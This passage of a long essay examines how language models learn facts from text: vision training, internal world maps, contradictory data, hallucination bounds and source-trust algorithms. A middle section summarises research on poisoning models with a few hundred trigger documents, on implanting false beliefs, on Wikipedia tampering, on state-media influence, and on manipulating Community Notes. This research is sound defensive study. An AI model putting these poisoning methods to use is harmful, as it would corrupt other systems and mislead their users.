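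The models with vision did no better than the text-only models on the synonym test, where BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest. In the four pairs of models that allowed a direct comparison, training on images raised accuracy on the questions by between 1.6 and 3.4 percentage points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69 per cent correctly, compared with 86 per cent for a group of seven graduate students. It fell behind only on the visual questions, where it scored 60 per cent and the students 85. Although it had never touched, tasted or smelled anything, it scored 92 per cent on the questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, compared with 88 per cent for the students.

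Many of the visual questions are about what happens to a shape when someone turns, folds or cuts it, so answering them doesn't depend on knowing what things look like. One asked where the bottom edge of a rectangle ends up after the rectangle flips around its left side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sensibly compared this to a door on its hinges, then put the bottom edge at the top. It needed better reasoning here rather than more knowledge of doors. *Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2024) describes a similar result from a very small test, in which models suggested stacking objects on a sphere to reach a platform. Giving one of the models a picture of the scene did not reliably help. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may not make the same mistakes.

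On this benchmark, visual training added little to what the models knew about the physical world, and the best text-only models scored close to the students on the four senses other than sight. These results don't show that perception is useless. All four pairs showed a gain, which makes a small benefit more likely than none. The visual training used mostly still images with captions, and it came after the models had learned from text. The questions were all in text, so the models with vision had nothing to look at while answering.

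An average score can also hide a benefit on some kinds of question. *Does Vision Pre-Training Impact How Models Handle Concreteness?* (2026) compared two pairs of models on text-only tests. The models in each pair were built on the same language model, and the gap in their accuracy grew as the wording became more concrete.

A model that accepts images may also fail to use them. Xie and Alanwar gave six models images and text that disagreed. An ideal observer would weight each source in proportion to its reliability. The models shifted their weighting in the right direction, but at only 11 to 82 per cent of the ideal rate, and many answers copied the text. Given a photograph of the bridge's opening with "1931" on a banner and "1932" in the caption, such a model might well repeat the caption's date.

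### Maps of colour, places and streets

Earlier researchers had looked for traces of the physical world inside text-only models. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between models' internal representations of colour words partly match the distances between colours as people see them. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of places and historical figures to Meta's Llama 2 models and fitted a simple formula to predict coordinates or dates from the models' internal representations. For the largest model, the formula explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the positions of places around the world, but less than half within New York City.

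These findings surprised many people, who had assumed that a text predictor would store only which words go together. But a formula like Gurnee and Tegmark's shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. The formula also recovers geography as people wrote about it, including their mistakes. For example, a model trained on old atlases would presumably have coordinates for Sandy Island, which appeared on maps but does not exist.

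A model can also learn a false map from true directions. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn routes between places in New York City, based on taxi journeys. The models produced legal turns almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' answers, it contained many streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles or crossing over other streets. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, forcing the models to take detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

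Every training route was possible in the real city, so the false streets did not come from false sources. The models had learned rules that worked on ordinary routes, which rarely expose the errors in such rules. Models trained on random wandering, which covers more of the possible turns, recovered a better map. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument that a network good enough at predicting text must learn about the process that produced it. The taxi models predicted very well, but predicting the routes they learned from required little accuracy about the rest of the city.

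### Whether text and images lead to one representation

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is correct, a good enough text-only model would represent the world in much the same way as a model trained on images.

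To test this, the researchers ran about a thousand pictures through vision models and their captions through language models. For each captioned picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar and the ten that a language model did, then counted how many appeared on both lists. Better language models overlapped more with vision models.

The highest score was about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of model have something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also accepted that their argument for full convergence applies only where pictures and words carry the same information, and doubted that any description could convey what it is like to see a total solar eclipse.

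Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the agreement about the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

The comparison is most informative when the vision model has learned without captions, because otherwise both models may have learned the similarity from what people wrote. Xie and Alanwar report that vision systems trained without language now match those trained with it, so such comparisons are possible. Even a high score would leave many facts undetermined, because two models can both represent the bridge as similar to other bridges but represent its colour differently.

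### A test on facts that no text states

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if text-only and grounded models show no measurable differences, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question at hand. No comparison described so far is a clean test, because the models differ in other ways or the answers are easy to find in text. A cleaner experiment would train two models from scratch on the same documents, adding images or sensor readings for one and an equal amount of extra text for the other to keep the amount of training equal. Both models would then answer questions about facts that none of the documents state.

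For an ideal reasoner, the value of the sensory input is easy to define. Let T be the text, S the sensory input and f a possible answer. The reasoner chooses the most probable answer, so its expected gain in accuracy from S is

Δ = E[max P(f | T, S)] − E[max P(f | T)]

where max picks the most probable f and E averages over the questions and the evidence. Suppose that researchers discover some new species of bird and publish only their family and habitat. If 60 per cent of similar birds are brown and no other clue helps, the best text-only guess about colour is right 60 per cent of the time. If photographs raise this to 95 per cent, Δ is 35 percentage points. For the question of whether the birds have feathers, Δ is practically zero, because any reader can infer the answer. An ideal reasoner never expects to lose accuracy by looking, but a real model might gain less than Δ, as the experiments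 with conflicting images and captions suggest.

In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment of this kind, training a model on lists of Othello moves together with pictures of the board. The moves already determine the position, so Δ is zero for any question about the board. Pictures might help a model learn faster or make fewer mistakes, but they can't add information about the position. A test on the physical world would need both questions with a large Δ and questions with a small one.

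The hardest part would be ensuring the documents don't contain the answers. OLMoTrace and similar tools can match a model's output to its training text when developers make that text public, but matching exact wording can miss paraphrases. Using objects made or discovered after the documents were written would be safer.

Questions about traits such as the new birds' weight or foot shape would be more revealing than questions about their colours, which nobody expects a text-only model to guess reliably. A very careful reader could work out such traits by combining many facts about similar animals. If text-only models caught up on these questions as their reasoning improved, much of their current shortfall would be due to weaker reasoning. If they stayed behind while models with cameras kept improving, the missing information would probably have to come from the senses.

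## What training on contradictory text does to a model

On many questions, a model's training text contains both right and wrong answers. A model that predicts this text well reproduces the mixture, as in the treaty example, which suggests that training favours a true claim only as much as the text does. Sutskever's argument about compression gives a reason to think training favours true claims more strongly than that. One rule of arithmetic predicts the right answers to thousands of problems, but careless slips follow no rule, so a model would have to store each one separately. If training favours whatever takes less space to store, it should favour right answers even when wrong ones are equally common.

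### Every problem solved twice

Krestnikov tested this idea by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, each wrong solution had its own random error, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, where the last number should be 15. In another version, all the wrong solutions to one type of problem used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

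Researchers usually measure a model's preference for right answers by comparing the probability of the right solution with that of one wrong solution, which overstates that preference. Suppose a problem has ten plausible errors and the model has no preference for right answers, so it gives the right one a probability of 50 per cent, matching its share of the text. If the model can't predict which error will appear, it splits the other 50 per cent evenly among the ten, giving each 5 per cent. The right answer is then ten times as probable as any single wrong answer, even though the total probability of an error is 50 per cent.

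Krestnikov's remedy was to add up every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced, an average of 12 per problem:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

A model that only copies the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, no matter how it distributes its wrong answers.

With random slips, the right solution's share was 59.0 per cent in the largest of the main models, which had 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The share was 77.6 per cent when the right solution was compared only with the wrong solution that appeared in the training text. On a second set of problems, built differently, the summed measure was 59.4 per cent. So training favoured right answers over random slips, but by about nine percentage points above an even split, a third of the margin in the one-to-one comparison.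 On the main problems, smaller models showed no preference for the right answer, but their scores are hard to interpret because very small models also give a lot of probability to answers that never appeared in their training text.

Against a single false rule, the right solution had no advantage at any size. Its share ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, mostly falling short of 50 because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share ranged from 46.7 to 49.3 per cent. Krestnikov found the same thing in ordinary prose, using Wikipedia paragraphs altered consistently throughout the set, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in 46 to 49 per cent of pairs.

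### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper relied on one-to-one comparisons and made three stronger claims: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that models favour a simple false rule over the true one, and that models of every size prefer right answers to random errors. Krestnikov withdrew all three in the revised version.

The main evidence for the claim about complexity came from models trained with several false rules, one of which the program picked at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the right answer's success in one-to-one comparisons from 47 to 79 per cent. On the summed measure, its share only moved from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent, because the second rule had split the wrong answers' half in two. In another test, Krestnikov used a single false rule that required the model to store 1, 4, 16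 or 64 numbers. If training penalised complexity, the right answer's share should have risen with the number stored, but at 86 million parameters it was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent. Compression could therefore still explain the nine-point advantage, but Krestnikov's experiments don't confirm that it does.

Whether the model could predict the error did make a difference. In further experiments, each false answer was the true product plus one of ten fixed amounts, and the experiments differed in how the amount was chosen. In the easiest version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the amount. The table gives results for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

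| What determined the false answer | Right answer's share (baseline about 50%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.5 to 56.8% |
| A pattern too hard for the models to learn | 53.2 to 56.1% |
| Two or three digits of the problem, a pattern they partly learned (two smallest sizes only) | 47.6 to 49.2% |
| One digit of the problem, a pattern they learned | 43.1 to 44.7% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.3 to 50.7% |
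| Nothing, as all answers were right | 96.4 to 99.0% |

At 474 million parameters, the right answer had about 43 per cent of the probability, the false answer that fitted the pattern had roughly 24, and other wrong answers shared the remaining 33. The right answer was still the most probable single answer on average, so the 43 to 45 per cent does not show a preference for the falsehood. Krestnikov could not tell whether the pattern had shifted the models towards the false system or had only made them less certain in their arithmetic.

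A model can prefer a single false rule to the truth if the false rule is more common in its training text. When the false rule made up 60 per cent of the text, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs, and at 80 per cent of the text it did so in 90 per cent. Comparing one false solution with one correct solution is fair here because the rule gives only one wrong answer. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would answer correctly 20 per cent of the time, but the 86-million-parameter model did so 36.1 per cent of the time.

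One false rule was an exception. It added the same amount to the first product in every problem and left the rest of the calculation correct, and the right answer kept 55.6 per cent against it at 86 million parameters. Correct arithmetic around a false step may put it at a disadvantage, but Krestnikov has not tested any explanation. The right answer also did better when problems that followed a false rule included checks from another area of mathematics, winning 60.5 per cent of pairs at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4 per cent. This suggests that a false rule does worse when its consequences are checked against other knowledge, which would support Hinton's proposal, but Krestnikov did not measure this case with the summed share.

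All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. Nearly all of the evidence comes from generated mathematics. The advantage over random errors may also depend on the design of the network. An older design with 413 million parameters gave the right answer only 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per cent for a newer design of about the same size.

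### Better than the players it copied

A user normally sees only one answer, and even a small difference in probability can decide which one. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out their most probable solutions, those trained with random slips got 52.8 per cent right and those trained with a false rule got 35.5 per cent. Some of that gap can arise without any preference for truth, because if different wrong answers split half of the probability between them, the right answer is the most probable one.

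A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable continuation. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add to 1. A model that gives 1712 a probability of 0.9 will write it 90 per cent of the time at τ = 1, about 99 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5 and almost always when τ is near zero. A low temperature also favours a false answer when that answer is the most probable. If 60 documents in 100 give the wrong year, a model at τ = 0.1 writes the wrong year 98 per cent of the time.

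In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this effect to train chess models, some of which played better than the people they learned from. The models had 50 million parameters and learned only by predicting the next character in records of online games. They were never given the rules. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at about 1500, while the third played no better than the best players in its training data.

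The explanation is a majority vote among the players. Weak players often play sensibly and then blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so the good move gets the most votes. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that copied the players perfectly and learned equally from all of them could not outperform the best of them at temperature 1. Such a model chooses each move with the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a vote. This raised the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, mostly because of large gains in a small number of positions.

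Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its teachers' errors were too similar. In their data, the moves of players rated up to 1500 varied less than those of weaker groups. A player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but players rated 1500 are weaker than those rated 2000 mostly because they all lack some of the same knowledge, which a vote among them can't supply.

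Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to facts in a follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of people, places and occupations, and generated text about it by simulated experts. A small language model trained on text from 100 experts, who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and 80 gave wrong ones, but the wrong answers varied so much that fewer than 20 experts agreed on any one of them.

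In theory, the most common answer can be correct even when fewer authors know it. Suppose that one author in 100 knows the bridge opened in 1931 and the other 99 each pick one of ten years, including 1931, at random. With unlimited text from all of them, 1931 gets 10.9 per cent of the mentions and every other year gets 9.9 per cent, so a model at temperature zero answers correctly. But if two of the 99 copy 1932 from the misprinted plaque instead of guessing, 1932 gets 11.7 per cent and 1931 only 10.7, so the model answers 1932.

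Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, but describe a condition under which a model can still do better than each of its sources. With two authors, the one who writes more about a question must tend to be more accurate on it. For example, lawyers write more about law than other people do, so their answers may outnumber popular mistakes even if the model can't recognise who is a lawyer. The condition is unlikely to hold for subjects that attract enthusiastic amateurs. A model can also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none could answer alone.

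### False claims that many documents share

Outside the laboratory, favoring the most common claim leads to errors when many documents contain the same false claim. Famous myths are relatively easy to handle because many people have written corrections, but false claims that few documents contradict are harder.

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, how a model represented an implanted falsehood depended heavily on the claim's plausibility. The researchers trained simple formulas, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal numbers. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events later than the model's original training text and three of five about somewhat earlier events. The model had learned nothing from its original training that contradicted the claims about later events. By these measures, it represented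 the falsehoods the probes missed in the same way as things it had learned normally.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. They tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and none consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one case the model's reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little reason to criticise their own firm beliefs. The result counts against the hope that a model will correct a planted error by reasoning, although 1,200 tokens is short by the standards of late 2026.

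False claims in a model's instructions are less durable than those learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to believe whatever facts were stated at the top of its prompt. The training data contained a few hundred documents for each of many false facts, with the relevant fact always stated at the top. The resulting model adopted such facts more than an ordinary model would, but gave them up under argument more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

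The firmest of these false beliefs came from training on thousands of documents per claim, but attacks with other aims have needed far fewer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to affect models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents trained the models to produce unwanted behaviour in response to a hidden trigger. Ordinary text rarely contains such a trigger, so adding more of it probably does little to weaken this effect. A false date for a famous treaty, however, would have to compete with every document that gives the true one, so the figure of 250 shouldn't be applied to well-documented facts, though it may be a better guide for obscure ones.

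Evidence from medicine bears more directly on factual belief. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of the training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8 per cent, but scores on standard tests did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the increase. A filter that compared the model's answers with a database of established medical relationships caught 92 per cent of the unsafe ones, though about one in five of its alarms was false.

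An attacker can get false documents into the training text without much difficulty. According to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), someone who tampered with Wikipedia at the right moments could control up to 0.27 per cent of a typical pretraining dataset. Filters that look for abusive or garbled text would probably miss a well-written false claim.

Governments already produce repeated text on a much larger scale. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that also appeared in news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions,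 the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a reader who counted how many websites made a claim would mistake copies for independent sources.

Waight and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 2 on state-scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and random Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The researchers also tested commercial models on 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. The models described a government more favourably in its country's main language where the press was less free. This result is a correlation, and the researchers say that none of their six studies is decisive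 alone. They measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true, and an answer can favour a government by omitting facts without stating anything false.

They think this influence has been largely unintentional, since the articles were written for people, but warn that states now have a reason to write for models. The opportunity is greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, puts state media's share of Uyghur web data as high as 17.8 per cent. It also finds that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposite positions on Crimea, so a model trained on both is at least exposed to the disagreement.

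Censorship can remove that disagreement. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, gives this as a reason for filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training text. Russian law punishes some opinions, so agreement among Russian web pages on those subjects is partly a result of the law. Lewis's dissenting witnesses are missing, and a model can't infer their testimony from the remaining pages. The developers had to use what they knew about the country to decide which sources to distrust, and a developer with other loyalties could use the same kind of filter to remove true claims.

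### Facts that appear only once

Claims that appear only once in the training data lead a model to invent facts, even when every document is correct. Kalai and Vempala derive a lower bound on how often this happens from the share of facts that occur only once.

The main example is a collection of posts, all true, that each report what somebody had for lunch, where and when. If one post is removed at random, its lunch will be missing from the collection if and only if no other post mentioned it. The share of posts whose lunch appears exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next post will report a lunch the model has never seen. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If half of the posts report lunches that occur once, about half of future posts will report new ones.

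A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance. Such a model must also write about unseen lunches roughly half the time. But it has no means of telling which of the unseen lunches took place, and there are vastly more plausible lunches that didn't. So nearly half of what it writes about lunch will be false. In the simplest version of the theorem, the rate of invented facts satisfies, for at least 99 per cent of possible training sets,

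rate ≥ M − C − 300F ÷ H − 7 ÷ √n

where M is the share of facts that appear once, C measures how badly calibrated the model is, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods and n is the number of documents. With a million documents the last term is 0.007, and F ÷ H is tiny for things like lunches. The proof also assumes that no unseen claim is much more probable than the rest.

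Kalai and Vempala point out that the argument doesn't cover facts that follow rules, such as sums, or facts that appear many times. Most published articles, for example, appear in several lists and bibliographies, so it isn't statistically inevitable that a model will invent references. When models do invent them, there must be another cause, perhaps the models' limited capacity.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts that occur only once in training relates to the rate of hallucination. They used very simple models that choose each item based only on the previous one, and trained thousands of them on true facts about films, such as the actor, director and year. As that share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the rate of invented films rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. It did not reach 100 per cent because calibration also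 got worse, which the theorem allows for.

The formula also suggests that deliberately miscalibrating a model in the right direction could make it invent less. Miao and Kearns repeated as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, which made models overconfident about those examples and less likely to produce new combinations. This reduced invention by up to 40 per cent without lowering accuracy, including in language models they trained further on short biographies. But repetition also makes a model more confident in any errors the repeated examples contain, such as a wrong birthday in an obituary.

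A model can also avoid inventing a birthday by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues stress that invention is inevitable only in models that have had no training beyond pretraining, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. They argue that later training doesn't produce this behaviour because most tests reward guessing. These tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

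"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so a blind guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, would lose about nine points on average. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

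## Whether a model can tell which sources to trust

When two accounts conflict, people usually believe the source they trust more. The bridge calculations treated trust as the probability that an author is right, and assumed it was 0.7 for every author. A reader who has only documents must estimate these probabilities by comparing each source's claims with the others' claims on many subjects. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and have shown mathematically which part of it a reader can solve.

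### Scoring sources and claims together

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published an influential method for working out patients' true responses from the answers several clinicians had recorded, without knowing how reliable each clinician was. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, they assumed that the clinicians' answers are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed.

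Later programs did something similar for databases and websites, an approach called truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the principle they share. A source scores well if its claims score well, and a claim scores well if high-scoring sources make it. The program starts with a guess about how reliable each source is, scores the claims, uses those scores to rescore the sources, and repeats until the scores barely change. TruthFinder, an early program for the web, also lets similar claims support each other, so a report that a patient is 175 cm tall counts as some support for 176 cm.

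Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, give a simple version in formulas before describing the larger system they built at Google. A source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A, and each of n false values with probability (1 − A) ÷ n. Its report therefore multiplies the odds of the value it gives, against any other value, by

nA ÷ (1 − A)

The source's new accuracy is the average probability of all the claims it makes. Every source starts at 0.8.

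Li and colleagues illustrate truth discovery with three sources that report where six politicians were born.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

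Each politician has ten possible false birthplaces, so each report in the first round multiplies the odds of the birthplace it names by 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 40. Kenya has two reports, Hawaii has one and nine other places have none, so Kenya's probability is 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 40 + 9) = 0.97. Doing this for all six politicians and averaging the probabilities gives the new accuracies.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
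|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of source 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of source 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of source 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Probability of Kenya for Obama | | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Probability of Hawaii for Obama | | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Probability of Delhi for Gandhi | | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Probability of Porbandar for Gandhi | | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Source 1 loses credibility because the other two sources agree with each other and contradict it on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. In the second round, its reports multiply the odds by only about 6, so Delhi falls behind and Kenya becomes less probable. After further rounds, Kenya, the wrong answer, still has a probability of about 0.7.

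Li and colleagues list Hawaii and Porbandar, the right answers, as what truth discovery would find here. Truth discovery can side with a minority, as they want to show, but these eighteen claims are not enough to single out those answers. Source 2 agrees with source 1 only on Washington, and source 3 agrees with source 1 only on Obama. Sources 2 and 3 otherwise have the same pattern of agreement, so agreement alone gives a program no more reason to accept Hawaii from source 2 than Maryland from source 3.

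One checked answer is enough to tell the sources apart. If somebody confirms that Obama was born in Hawaii and the program holds that answer fixed, the three sources' accuracies after one round are 0.23, 0.87 and 0.54. In the second round, the probability that Gandhi was born in Porbandar rises to 0.74. The answer about Obama affects the one about Gandhi because the program assumes that each source is equally reliable about both men.

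Google's researchers ran a more elaborate version of this method on 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from over two billion web pages. The method also estimated how often the programs misread a page, since their mistakes were far more common than false statements on the pages. The researchers examined 100 random websites that the method had scored above 0.9 for accuracy and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all were in the bottom half for accuracy. Comparing claims therefore gave information about reliability that popularity did not.

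### Two readings of the same reports

The birthplace example leaves a tie between two sources, but yes-or-no questions have a deeper ambiguity that affects all the sources at once. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and that the sources answer independently. If source i is right with probability rᵢ, the probability of a set of answers is the product of one factor per source, which is rᵢ if its answer is right and 1 − rᵢ if it is wrong.

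If the correct answer to every yes-or-no question were reversed and each source's reliability changed from r to 1 − r, the probability of the sources' answers would stay the same. For example, three sources answer yes, yes and no. If the truth is yes and their reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the probability of those answers is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. If the truth is no and their reliabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability is again 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. The same is true of every question, so no number of additional answers would distinguish the two cases.

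Agreement can still reveal a lot. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, describe each source by θ = 2r − 1, which is 1 if the source is always right, 0 if it guesses and −1 if it is always wrong. For two sources, let C be the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. With independent sources C₁₂ = θ₁θ₂, and so

θ₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ ÷ C₂₃

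In the example, sources 1 and 2 would agree on 74 per cent of questions, sources 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and sources 2 and 3 on 62 per cent, which makes C₁₂ = 0.48, C₁₃ = 0.32 and C₂₃ = 0.24. Then θ₁² = 0.64, so θ₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first source is right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. Without checking any answers, a reader can learn how far each source's accuracy is from chance and which sources are on the same side of chance, but not whether that side is above or below it.

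Researchers usually settle which sources to trust by assumption. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) assumes that most sources do better than chance. According to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014), it is also enough to assume that the sources do at least as well as chance on average, or that one particular source does. For three well-designed classification programs, *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (2020) decides between the possibilities that all three work and that all three have failed by asking which is more likely. This reasoning is sensible for programs that engineers have built and tested, but weaker for three pamphlets on a disputed subject.

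Truth-discovery programs often start by assuming that sources are mostly reliable. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), a comparison of 12 programs including TruthFinder, starts every source with a trust score of 0.8 because that value gave most of the programs their best results. Starting this way favours the answer that most sources give, which can be wrong. Li and colleagues cite a task in which 18 systems extracted facts from text, and 62 per cent of the true answers each came from only one or two systems.

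Checked answers are a safer starting point. When Dong and colleagues based their initial accuracy estimates on Freebase, a large database of facts, the average squared error of their system's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the answers they used to measure the error, so the improvement on new facts may be smaller. Knowing how often the answer is "yes" can also help. A doctor who knows that 10 per cent of people have a disease can reject the reversed reading of a set of test results because it implies that 90 per cent have it.

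If a reader knows that a source is usually wrong on yes-or-no questions, the source is still useful, because the reader can believe the opposite of what it claims. A source that is right 10 per cent of the time is then as informative as one that is right 90 per cent of the time, and only a source that guesses is worthless.

A source can be reliable on one subject and wrong on another. A nineteenth-century medical textbook might pass every check on the bones of the hand and still attribute disease to bad air. Some methods therefore estimate a source's reliability separately for each subject. Checked answers in one subject then help less in judging the source on another, which is a problem because readers most need checked answers on the subjects where those answers are hardest to get.

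It is easier to tell which sources to trust when a question has many possible answers, because independent mistakes tend to differ, as they did for Lewis's witnesses. Dong and colleagues rely on this when they assume that a wrong source is equally likely to give any of the false values. The ambiguity returns if mistakes follow a rule. For example, if every source dates every event one year late, their reports are as consistent with each other as accurate ones would be.

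Volunteers on the social network X write and rate Community Notes, which correct or add context to posts. A program estimates which notes are helpful and filters out low-quality raters. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the program on more than 15,000 simulated sets of ratings. When enough raters worked together to bury helpful notes with a particular slant, they could suppress almost all of those notes with little effect on other notes, and the filter no longer identified the bad raters.

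Judging sources by agreement can also change how they behave. X scores contributors by whether their ratings match the eventual consensus, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that this gives them a reason to anticipate it. The study links this incentive to conformity among contributors with minority views and to less participation on controversial posts. If contributors choose ratings to match the consensus they expect, those ratings are not independent evidence for it.

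### Copies that look like experts

Copying is a more extreme loss of independence, and a program that doesn't account for it can rank the copies above every other source. Suppose that three websites publish the same text, which is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions. They always agree, so C is 1 for each pair. Bonald and Combes's formula then gives θ² = 1 × 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and the program rates the websites as always right.

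It also underrates an honest source. An independent historian who is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with the websites on 58 per cent of questions, so C is 0.16. The program prefers to judge the historian by the two other sources that agree most strongly, which are two of the copies. It therefore calculates θ² = 0.16 × 0.16 ÷ 1, which corresponds to a reliability of only 58 per cent. The formula is correct for the independent sources it assumes, but nothing in these numbers reveals that the assumption is false. (*Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* was luckier with a data set about mushrooms, where the equations gave nonsensical answers.)

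Programs that look for copying between sources give the most weight to shared mistakes. Suppose two sources are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with ten equally likely false answers. If they work independently, they both give the true answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the same false answer with probability 10 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.004. If one copies the other, these probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.2. Copying therefore makes a shared true answer 1.25 times as likely and a shared mistake 50 times as likely.

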